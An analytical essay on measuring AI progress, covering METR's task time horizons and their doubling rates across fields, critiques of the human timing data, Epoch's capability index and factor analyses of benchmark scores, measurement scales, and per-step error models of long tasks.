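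The 20-month doubling time for self-driving is much harder to explain in this way. The figure is based on Tesla, whose drivers may switch the system on only where they expect it to work, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, so a chart of the best self-driving system might look different. But to match even the slowest-growing of the software, mathematics and science tests, Tesla's horizon would have had to quadruple each year instead of growing by half.

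Computer use is a better case for a shared rate. A gap of 40 to 100 times is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about two years at four months per doubling, which matches METR's description of computer use as about two years behind. Many of the failures may also have a simple cause, because the paper on OSWorld, one of the two computer-use tests, reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of sampled failures. However, METR is highly uncertain about OSWorld because it had no breakdown of scores by difficulty. It also had few fields with short horizons, so it could not tell whether such fields usually catch up or stagnate.

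Even if two fields improve at the same rate, we can infer little about the horizon in one from the horizon in the other. Epoch AI cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu in which chess programs already had horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s, and would have horizons of decades today. The conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative, but even if it is right, computers at the time could not do a day's office work. At the other extreme, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes, according to the METR author's note.

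### Newer measurements

The comparison across fields used data from 2025 and earlier. *Think Fast* (2026) gives more recent growth rates by field for a narrower skill, answering without first writing out any reasoning. Doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days, so task length grew by a factor of between 1.9 and 2.8 a year, a much narrower spread than METR found. But several fields contain few benchmarks, and when the researchers added longer tasks, the doubling time for all fields together was 319 days, with an uncertainty range of 155 to 612 days. Estimates for single fields are unlikely to be more precise than that, so these results fit a common rate about as well as they fit different ones.

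METR's own suite has grown too. METR (2026) reports that the long-run doubling time stayed at exactly 196 days after it introduced a larger version, Time Horizon 1.1. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because METR did not test GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 again, and both fits use the same results for them. Growth since 2023 has been faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives METR's figures with their 95% confidence intervals:

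| Period | Doubling time | Confidence interval | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 162–223 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 days | 6.9 times |

Estimates for individual models are much less certain than these rates. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. That range covers about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days, so the estimate can't show whether growth sped up in early 2026. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

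The intervals widen because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, its success rate would fall to 50% only on tasks longer than those in the suite. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it was using. Cotra, who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the suite has few long tasks, and that the human completion times for these are more often guesses.

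Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. He also doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for several weeks to do one.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) says that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that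 rate, it would grow tenfold in a year. These figures are third-hand, but the doubling time is close to the four months that METR had found since 2024.

Models did much worse on the new tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that ability is uneven even within the work of an AI researcher. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows the same, with success rates ranging from 25% for writing certain kinds of code to 79% for monitoring training runs. But one round of results isn't enough to calculate a growth rate. Models might be improving at judgement as fast as at programming, but from a much lower starting point, or they might hardly be improving at all.

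### Are the tasks and human times good enough?

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's measurements are too poor to show how fast AI is improving. He starts with the tasks, which differ from real work in ways that METR itself lists. A program scores every task, no other people or AI agents take part, resources are rarely scarce, a single mistake seldom ruins the result, and little changes unless the model acts. METR rated its tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors, and no model in the original paper succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the main result.

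METR's defence concerns growth rather than the level of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a reader's notes on the paper, reports that the doubling trends were similar for messier and tidier tasks. This is a good reply for the tasks in the suite, but a program can score even the messier ones, so the reply doesn't cover work whose quality is a matter of judgement.

Witkin also objects that models may have seen some of the answers. About 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. METR used only some of the HCAST tasks, drawn from 46 groups of similar tasks, and Witkin identified 35 of those groups. Solutions were public for 11 of them, and the tasks alone were public for 10 more. He concludes that almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks in METR's suite are at risk. This estimate is rough because groups can differ in size and a public task without its solution helps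 a model much less. Leaked answers would lengthen the horizons, but they would speed up growth only if newer models benefited from them more than older ones did.

Witkin mainly criticizes how METR measured the time humans take. METR found the people it timed mostly through its employees' professional contacts, and it had only about three successful attempts per task. It also paid them by the hour, which Witkin considers a bizarre way to measure how long something takes. The fastest person on each task got a bonus equal to their hourly rate times the average time people spent on it. On a task that averaged two hours, someone earning $80 an hour would get $160 for being the fastest. Finishing an hour sooner would cost them $80 in pay, so it would be worth it only if it raised their chance of winning the bonus by more than 50 percentage points.

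Epoch AI, by contrast, thinks the same pay scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early so that they could move on to tasks with better expected earnings. METR leaves failed attempts out of its averages, and according to the author's note, counting them as evidence of a longer task would increase the estimates. The pay could therefore have made the measured times too long or too short.

The timed workers' lack of context is a clearer source of error. On real problems in METR's own code, the engineers who maintain that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR hired to provide task times. METR acknowledges this limit and likens its times to those of a new hire or a freelancer. If all its times were too long by the same factor in that range, the horizons would be 5 to 18 times shorter in experts' time, but the doubling time would stay the same. At one doubling every seven months,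 models would reach any given horizon 16 to 29 months later than the graph shows.

Readers of Transformer, which published Witkin's essay, defended the trend in a similar way. Witkin replies that the errors are probably not uniform. Experts may save little time on short tasks and a lot on long ones, which would make the real growth slower.

We can estimate how much slower growth would be. According to the METR author's note, the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the shortest times are right, the longest are 5 times too long, and the error grows steadily in between, the range shrinks to 11 doublings and a seven-month doubling time becomes 8.5 months. If the longest times are 18 times too long, the doubling time becomes about 10 months. Horizons would still more than double every year, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the graph should not change anyone's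 views at all.

His criticism of the confidence intervals is more damaging to claims about recent acceleration. METR calculates the intervals by resampling its tasks and model runs while keeping the human times fixed, so they leave out any error in those times. According to the author's note, adding random errors to the times made little difference, but an error shared across tasks would not average out as random errors do. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human times. If METR systematically overestimated or underestimated the length of those tasks, it could have misjudged how much growth sped up in 2025.

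Witkin also denies that the comparison across fields supports METR's trend. He argued in Transformer that many of the human times are guesses, that the tasks are just as unrealistic, and that developers train their models for all of these benchmarks, so the same errors could affect every field. He has a point about mathematics and coding, where some of the times come from one METR researcher's own practice. Most of this criticism doesn't apply to the self-driving data, which come from cars on real roads and needed no hired timers. They are also the only data in the comparison that don't come from a benchmark, and they show by far the slowest growth.

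## Do the tests move together because they measure one ability?

The strongest version of the claim is that scores rise together because they all depend on one general ability. The wide range of doubling times that METR found doesn't refute this, since tests can improve at different rates and still have a common cause. High correlations between tests seem to support it, but they can arise in two ways that are easy to confuse. Models that do better than others of the same age on one test may tend to do better on other tests too, or newer models may beat older ones on everything.

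### Better models or just newer ones?

Suppose that two companies each release one model a year. Company P concentrates on science and company Q on programming.

| Year | Company | Science test (%) | Programming test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 30 | 20 |
| 1 | Q | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | P | 60 | 50 |
| 2 | Q | 50 | 60 |
| 3 | P | 90 | 80 |
| 3 | Q | 80 | 90 |

Across all six models, the correlation between the science and programming tests is 0.92, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But within each year, the model that is better at science is worse at programming, a correlation of −1. All of the positive correlation comes from scores on both tests rising over time.

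Analysts can compare models of the same age, and they can also measure how far each score is from the trend for its date. Here, P's models always score 5 points above the year's average in science and 5 points below it in programming, which is evidence against the tests measuring one ability.

Published correlations between benchmarks usually mix the effect of a shared ability with the effect of models improving over time. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, meaning that they put models in a similar order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different ones, such as mathematics and coding. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, so this small gap need not be a sign of general ability. Capability can track release date closely. *The Price of Intelligence*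 (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between release date and its own measure of capability across 757 models, and concludes that its data leave open whether capability has one dimension or several.

### How the ECI puts different tests on one scale

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where students who need to be compared have often taken different exams. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies it to AI models and whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula behind it:

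score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's discrimination, and σ turns log-odds into a score. The formula allows each model only one value of C, which has to explain the model's results on every test.

For example, suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a discrimination of 1, and the easy test has a difficulty of 0. Model A has taken both tests, but model B has taken only the hard one.

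| | Easy test (D = 0) | Hard test (D = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (C = 1) | 73% | 27% |
| Model B (C = 2) | 88% (predicted) | 50% |

A scored 73% on the easy test, which corresponds to log-odds of 1, so A's ability is 1. A scored 27% on the hard test, which corresponds to log-odds of −1, so that test's difficulty must be 2. B got half the questions right on the hard test, so its ability equals that test's difficulty of 2, and the formula predicts that B will score 88% on the easy test.

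If B scores close to 88% on the easy test, one number per model is enough to explain these results. If B scores 60%, and chance or a faulty test can't explain the difference, the tests must measure partly different things.

The prediction also depends on the discrimination. If the hard test had a discrimination of 2, its difficulty and B's ability would both be 1.5, and the prediction would fall to 82%. Analysts need scores from many models on the same tests to estimate these values.

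The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty, for example, leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a language test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. According to Epoch AI, the published index now combines 41 benchmarks and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It is disputed whether equal steps on this scale are equal amounts of progress.

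### How well does one number describe a model?

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They included only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. The formula accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, but part of this reflects that some benchmarks are harder than others. Within individual benchmarks, it accounted for an average of 71% of the variation for those with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40.

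The estimated pace of progress didn't depend on a few tests. When Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, dropping benchmarks at random, the median gain was 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 in the main analysis. The scale also predicted METR's time horizons better than most individual benchmarks did. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%.

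However, the good fit is only weak evidence about the shape of the curves. Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and the line fitted about equally well.

It also can't separate general ability from the passage of time. The formula contains no dates, but it will give newer models higher abilities because they usually score higher. In the invented example with companies P and Q, giving the two models from each year the same ability would account for 96% of the variation in scores on each test, even though the companies have opposite strengths.

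### How many dimensions do the scores have?

A principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. It then looks for a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the rest as possible, and so on. If n tests all correlate with one another equally, at r, the first component accounts for this share of the variation:

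share = (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

The first principal component would explain 20% of the variance in five unrelated tests, and 77% in five tests with a correlation of 0.71 between each pair. A large first component therefore mostly reflects how strongly the tests correlate, and doesn't explain why they do.

Factor analysis, a related method, separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each test (*From Benchmarks to Skills*, 2025).

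Psychologists have used these methods since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed a general intelligence to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the first component explains 40–60% of the variance in human test results. In early studies of language models, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023, using 29 models, but Ilić and Gignac found one dominant factor in 2024, using 591.

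Newer analyses mostly find one large dimension. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used the data behind the ECI. Krakauer used the scores of 19 models on five well-known tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) both used scores from Artificial Analysis, so their results are not independent. Zhu treated each reasoning setting of a model as a separate configuration.

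| Analysis | Data | Share of the first dimension | Further dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards, models with at least 8 scores | About half | A second, borderline significant |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% | A second with 7%, not significant |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | None |
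| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79% | None by the main criterion |

The figure from Epoch AI may be lower because Epoch AI used a wider range of tests, including some with images and computer use. It also had to estimate many missing scores from similar results, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.

The number of dimensions also depends on the rule for counting them. Zhu notes that *From Benchmarks to Skills* used a more permissive rule and found eight factors in 60 models and 44 benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes an 84-by-133 table of public scores as effectively two-dimensional, meaning that two numbers per model reproduce most of the pattern in the scores. Its method can predict many missing scores from this pattern, but not reliably for a model whose pattern of scores is unlike any other in the table.

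Adding more dimensions may improve predictions only a little. Zhu hid the results of one work-related benchmark at a time, GDPval among them, and predicted them from the other eleven. An average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors did better than the average only with linear prediction methods, and did worse with methods based on decision trees.

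### What remains after removing the time trend?

Krakauer fitted a straight line through each test's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below it. All ten correlations between the five tests remained positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Models that were unusually good for their date on one test therefore tended to be unusually good on the others. This is much better evidence of a general factor than the original 90%, but 19 models are a small sample.

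A straight line may also fail to remove the whole trend. Scores that follow an S-curve will be above the line in some periods and below it in others. If two tests have similar curves, their departures from the line will correlate even if the tests don't measure a common ability.

Zhu made a similar adjustment for time on the larger sample. The main criterion supported only one factor both before and after the adjustment, but Zhu extracted three to measure the adjustment's effect. The first factor's share of the variation common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this drop was −5.3 to 32.7 points, so time might explain none of the factor's dominance or a large part of it.

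Krakauer also compared models from the same period, using four tests. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from April to September 2024, and 64% among four later ones. Krakauer sees the decline as a sign that models are becoming more specialised. Four models are far too few to show that, since even random scores would produce a large first component. Saturation could also have weakened the correlations, because chance accounts for more of the difference between two models when both score near 100%.

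Krakauer also removed the general component itself, after which seven of the ten correlations were negative and the average was −0.24. This is partly because the five tests contribute almost equally to that component, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero. A model that is above expectation on one test then has to be below it on others, which forces the average correlation to about −0.25. But MATH and GPQA Diamond still had a correlation of 0.59, and GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval had one of 0.53, which suggests some narrower abilities within the general pattern.

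### Uneven profiles

Differences between companies' models are the clearest exceptions to the pattern of a single ability. In Epoch AI's analysis, the second component gives positive weight to tests of agentic work, such as completing office tasks on a computer, and negative weight to tests of vision and the hardest mathematics problems. Epoch AI calls this component "Claudiness" because the five models that rank highest on it are all Claude models. GPT-5 is at the opposite end.

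Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, than its overall ability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to do better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified.

The profiles can also change. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude's advantage in programming had lasted through most generations, but its weakness in mathematics might be shrinking. In mathematics, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one ECI point of their general level. A good all-round student can be better at history than at chemistry, and in the same way both patterns are compatible with a strong general factor, though they show that one number can't describe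 a model completely.

### What else could make all the scores rise?

Epoch AI contrasts two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

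More computing power could raise scores on different kinds of tests even if they measure separate abilities, because a developer can use it to train a model longer on mathematics, programming and everything else. Scores can also differ between models of the same age because of their size. OpenAI released GPT-5 mini and the smaller GPT-5 nano on the same day, and they scored 19% and 8% on FrontierMath in Epoch AI's data. If smaller models do worse on most tests, scores on those tests will correlate even after an analyst removes the time trend.

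Better training methods can also spread across the industry and raise many scores at once. Ho and colleagues estimate that such improvements would raise ability by about 0.3 units a year even if the computing power used for training stayed the same. That would be about half of the total gain, but the estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 0.1 to 0.5 units. Developers also train their models on much of the same internet text, which gives the models similar strengths.

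Ho and colleagues looked for signs that developers target particular tests. They compared nine recent benchmarks on which a major developer had published results with ten on which none had. Models appeared only 0.12 units more capable on the benchmarks that developers reported, or two to three months of progress, and chance could explain the difference. This is some evidence against training aimed at specific benchmarks. But developers may also train on tasks like those in the unreported tests, so the result doesn't show that improvements carry over from one skill to another.

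Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though that data might also improve other skills. A better test would be to train a model on one skill and measure whether unrelated ones improve. Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on an unusual new benchmark follow the general factor, but outsiders don't know what the models have seen in training.

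If developers have to fund each improvement separately, forecasters can't count on progress in neglected fields, and progress will stay broad only while developers keep investing in every field.

### Why one ability would not produce one curve

Even if all the tests measured one ability, scores would rise faster on tests with higher discrimination. If ability rises by 0.55 units a year, the odds of a correct answer double about every 15 months on a test with a discrimination of 1, and about every four months on a test with a discrimination of 4.

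In Krakauer's data, one component accounts for 90% of the variation across the five tests, yet the fitted trends rise by 9 points a year on MMLU and 34 on MATH. The record scores also follow different shapes. A logistic curve fits those on GPQA Diamond much better than a straight line does, while a straight line fits better on MATH.

A component analysis can't detect differences in how fast scores rise, because analysts first rescale every test's scores to the same average and spread. If scores on one test rise from 10% to 20% while scores on another rise from 10% to 90%, the rescaled scores can be identical.

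Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering also can't show whether ability is growing faster in one field than in the other. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method makes every index rise at the same overall pace as the general one. The indices can still show that a model is relatively good at mathematics.

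## Is the exponential in the AI or in the scale?

The best ECI scores rise in a nearly straight line, while METR's time horizons for many of the same models grow exponentially. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that the two graphs show the same progress in different units, and that neither unit truly measures capability. Lewis is right that the shape depends on the scale. But the choice of scale could not have produced the growth in hours by itself, so that growth is also evidence about the models.

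### What different scales can show

An ordinal scale gives only an order. The finishing places in a race show who was faster, but the second runner may have been a tenth of a second behind the winner and the third a minute behind the second. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. The increase from 10°C to 20°C is the same as from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, since the same two temperatures are 68° and 50° in Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as length or time, has equal steps and a true zero. Four hours is twice as long as two hours, whether measured in hours or minutes.

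Exponential growth is defined by ratios, so strictly speaking it requires a ratio scale. Temperatures of 1°C, 2°C, 4°C and 8°C double each time, but in Fahrenheit they are 33.8°, 35.6°, 39.2° and 46.4°, rises of 5%, 10% and 18%. On an interval scale we can still say that the increases are getting larger, because they double in both units. On an ordinal scale we can't say even that, because we could stretch or squeeze any part of the scale without changing the order, and so turn a straight line into an exponential or a plateau.

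A benchmark score is a ratio scale for the number of questions answered correctly, but not for the ability behind the answers. If one person gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first has 50% more correct answers, but Lewis points out that it would be absurd to call the first person 50% better at maths.

### Are equal steps on the ECI really equal?

The ECI's zero is arbitrary, so percentage growth on it is meaningless. On the original scale, Ho and colleagues put GPT-5 at 2.65 and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and 1.97, which makes GPT-5 46% or 35% higher. On the published index, GPT-5 is only 15% higher.

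A straight line on the ECI could still mean that models improve by equal amounts each year, if equal steps on the index are equal amounts of ability. Whether they are depends on the logistic formula that converts scores into ability. Under this formula, a rise from 95% to 99% on any one test counts as more than half as large as a rise from 50% to 95%. Under a linear formula, it would count as less than a tenth as large. Both formulas fitted the scores about equally well, so the data can't show which spacing is right.

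With better data, such a choice can rest on evidence rather than convention. Chess ratings once used a normal distribution to model players' performances. They now use a logistic curve, because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the normal distribution predicted. For AI benchmarks, that evidence would have to come from results near 0% and 100%, which are too noisy to settle the choice.

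Lewis thinks the choice of formula is a fairly minor problem, since any reasonable one would give a similar overall picture. He worries more about the assumption that the tests' curves differ only in difficulty and discrimination. Without that assumption, the method can only rank the models.

Plotting only the models' ranks gives a similar chart, because their ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with their ranks. But ranks are a poor measure of progress, because they depend on how many models are released. If a company released a much stronger model in one go, the top rank would rise by one, whereas reaching the same model through a hundred small releases would raise it by a hundred. Lewis suspects a milder version of this problem in the ECI, because test makers design new benchmarks around the models available at the time. The ECI formula can correct for this only if its assumption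 about the shape of the curves is right.

### From the share of tasks to hours

Hours have a true zero, so it makes sense to call the growth of time horizons exponential. But Lewis found that the logarithm of a model's time horizon rises almost in a straight line with the share of METR's tasks that the model solves. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points. If a model started with a 15-minute horizon and gained 6 points every six months, its horizon would be about 30 minutes after six months and about an hour after a year.

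| Months | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved (%) | 40 | 46 | 52 | 58 | 64 | 70 |
| Time horizon | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |

Progress would look linear on a chart of tasks solved but exponential on a chart of the horizon. This difference comes largely from METR's formula, which treats the logarithm of the horizon as the model's ability. Because METR gives every model the same tasks, the number a model solves almost determines that ability.

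The 6-point figure depends on which tasks METR chose. One second to 30 hours is almost 17 doublings, so if the tasks were spread evenly over them, each doubling would contain about 6% of the tasks. The real spread isn't quite even. The line bends at about 25%, where the shortest tasks run out, and Lewis uses this bend to question whether progress sped up in 2024.

A suite with a different spread of task lengths would give the same models a different score curve. For example, a suite could have 30 tasks that take people 1 hour, 2 hours and so on up to 30 hours. If models solved every task up to their horizon and none beyond it, those with horizons of 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours would score 7%, 13%, 27% and 53%, so their scores would grow exponentially too. The steady rise in the share of METR's tasks that models solve is therefore no more fundamental than the exponential rise in hours. It arises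 because a suite spread evenly over doublings of task length has as many tasks between one and two minutes as between one and two hours.

### Does human time grow exponentially with difficulty?

METR found exponential growth in other fields too, so the make-up of one suite can't be the whole explanation. Lewis proposes a more general one, in which each step up in difficulty multiplies the time a person needs:

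time taken ≈ 10^(difficulty − ability)

Someone who has memorised the multiplication tables can answer a multiplication question almost at once, while a child has to work it out. Lewis thinks a question from a doctoral exam in mathematics might take him weeks with the textbooks, much longer than it would take a doctoral student. If AI models could solve slightly harder problems every month, by equal steps, the time people need to solve those problems would grow exponentially. The exponential would then come from how people slow down on hard problems.

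Lewis supports this with findings from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities. The times people take on tests, from simple reactions to untimed online exams, roughly follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. A common model predicts the logarithm of the time from the question's difficulty and the person's ability, so a more able person is faster by a constant factor. METR's data look similar, in that different people's times for the same task differ by a multiple, as with METR's own engineers and the people it hired.

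These findings show that human times vary by multiplicative factors, but not that time grows exponentially with difficulty. Difficulty has no natural unit, and if we define it as the logarithm of the time taken, the exponential relationship is true by definition. Testing the relationship requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the time taken.

One candidate is the log-odds of an AI model's success, which METR assumes fall by the same amount each time the task length doubles. On METR's own suite, the coding test LiveCodeBench and AIME, they fell at about the same rate for weak and strong models, as the assumption requires. But METR says the data are noisy enough to fit other relationships too.

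The ECI method provides a further check, because it uses other benchmarks and no human times. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to about 60% of the models with METR results and kept the rest for validation:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 40 minutes |
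| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours | 2 hours 17 minutes, later about 3 hours |

A gain of 0.19 in capability doubles the horizon, so the steady gain of 0.55 a year that Ho and colleagues found would double it about every four months. Linear growth in capability therefore means exponential growth in the horizon. Which improvement was bigger also depends on the scale. The step from GPT-4 to o1 was almost twice as large as the step from o1 to GPT-5 in capability, but by the same formula it was only about a third as large in hours.

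This supports Lewis's claim that the two graphs show essentially the same thing. It is weaker evidence that ability really rises in equal steps, because both methods assume a logistic curve and could distort the results in the same way.

### Can one update outweigh all earlier progress?

Lewis also argues that reading time horizons directly as capability has absurd implications. He gives a 50% horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. On that reading, the 426-minute increase from this one update would be a greater advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Measured by the 80% horizon, the update would still be 40% as large as all earlier progress.

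These estimates are very uncertain, but Lewis finds the same pattern where the estimates are better. At both success rates, the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was larger than the total gain up to Opus 4.1. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Better data would not remove the problem, because any quantity that doubles every six months gains more in the latest seven months than in all the time before.

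For the same reason, we can learn little about AI in particular from the example. A savings account that doubles every ten years also earns more in its latest decade than in its whole earlier history, and nobody would conclude that money is the wrong unit for savings. The claim that Opus 4.6 added more capability than all its predecessors put together seems absurd only if "capability" means something like intelligence or technical achievement. If it means the longest job we can hand over, the claim may well be true.

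Exponential units also make it harder to say what counts as superhuman. If a mathematician with a doctorate is many thousands of times better at maths than a five-year-old, a model could be 100 times better than the average expert and still be far worse than the best expert. Lewis asks how long an average physicist in 1915 would have needed to discover general relativity. A number of hours would be a strange way to describe the gap between that physicist and Einstein.

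### How small gains per step add up

Long tasks can also turn small improvements into exponential growth without any assumption about how fast people work. Suppose that a task is a chain of steps, that each step has the same independent chance p of success, and that a single error ruins the whole task. The chance of completing n steps is then p^n. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to calculate the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to a chosen level s:

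number of steps = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

| Success per step | Errors per 1,000 steps | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.5% | 5 | 138 steps | 45 steps |
| 99.9% | 1 | 693 steps | 223 steps |

These three models would get almost the same score on a test of single steps, but the third can complete tasks ten times as long as the first. When errors are rare, halving the error rate per step doubles the horizon. The next table shows the success rate per step that a model needs for each doubling of its 50% horizon.

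| 50% horizon (steps) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success per step (%) | 50.0 | 70.7 | 84.1 | 91.7 | 95.8 | 97.9 | 98.9 |

The first doubling takes a gain of 21 points, and the last takes a gain of 1. Sinha and colleagues conclude that benchmarks made of short tasks can make progress seem to slow even while the length of the tasks a model can complete grows exponentially.

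However, the formula doesn't guarantee an exponential. The horizon doubles at regular intervals only if the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals, and whether it does depends on the models. If success per step rose from 99% by 0.1 percentage points a month, the horizon would double in the first five months, reach 693 steps after nine, and become infinite after ten. If success per step stopped improving at 99.5%, the horizon would stay at 138 steps.

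In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to METR's data, measuring tasks in minutes of human work instead of steps. If the risk of failure is the same in every minute, the 50% horizon is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. A model with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

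This model predicts that the 80% horizon is 32% as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80% horizon was 25% as long as its 50% horizon, and Ord considered the gap from his prediction within the margin of error. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that the two horizons double at nearly the same rate, every 207 and 204 days. Ord's model also explains this similarity, because halving the risk per minute doubles the horizon at every success rate.

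### Where the independence assumption fails

Sinha and colleagues tested a task that is a chain of equal steps. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. With a constant success rate of 99% per step, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

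The models' accuracy fell as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made, so the steps were not independent. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering did not. In a separate test, with many words in a single turn, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

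Models can also notice and correct their mistakes, which breaks the assumption in the other direction. Ord suggests that people may be better at this. They succeeded on about 50% of METR's tasks at an hour and a half. If their risk of failure were constant, their success rate would fall to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. He adds that a mix of abilities among the people tested could also produce this pattern, just as a mix of easy and hard tasks can.

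Ord later argued in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk also declines for AI models. He relied on an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a number k to the constant-risk model. The risk is constant if k is 1 and falls during the task if k is lower. Hamilton found values around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. The value for AI hardly changed as models improved, so horizons at every success rate would still have grown by the same factor. But the 50% horizon is more than 1,000 times as long as the 99% horizon if k is 0.6, compared with 70 times if k is 1. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, which is another reason to distrust estimates of that horizon.

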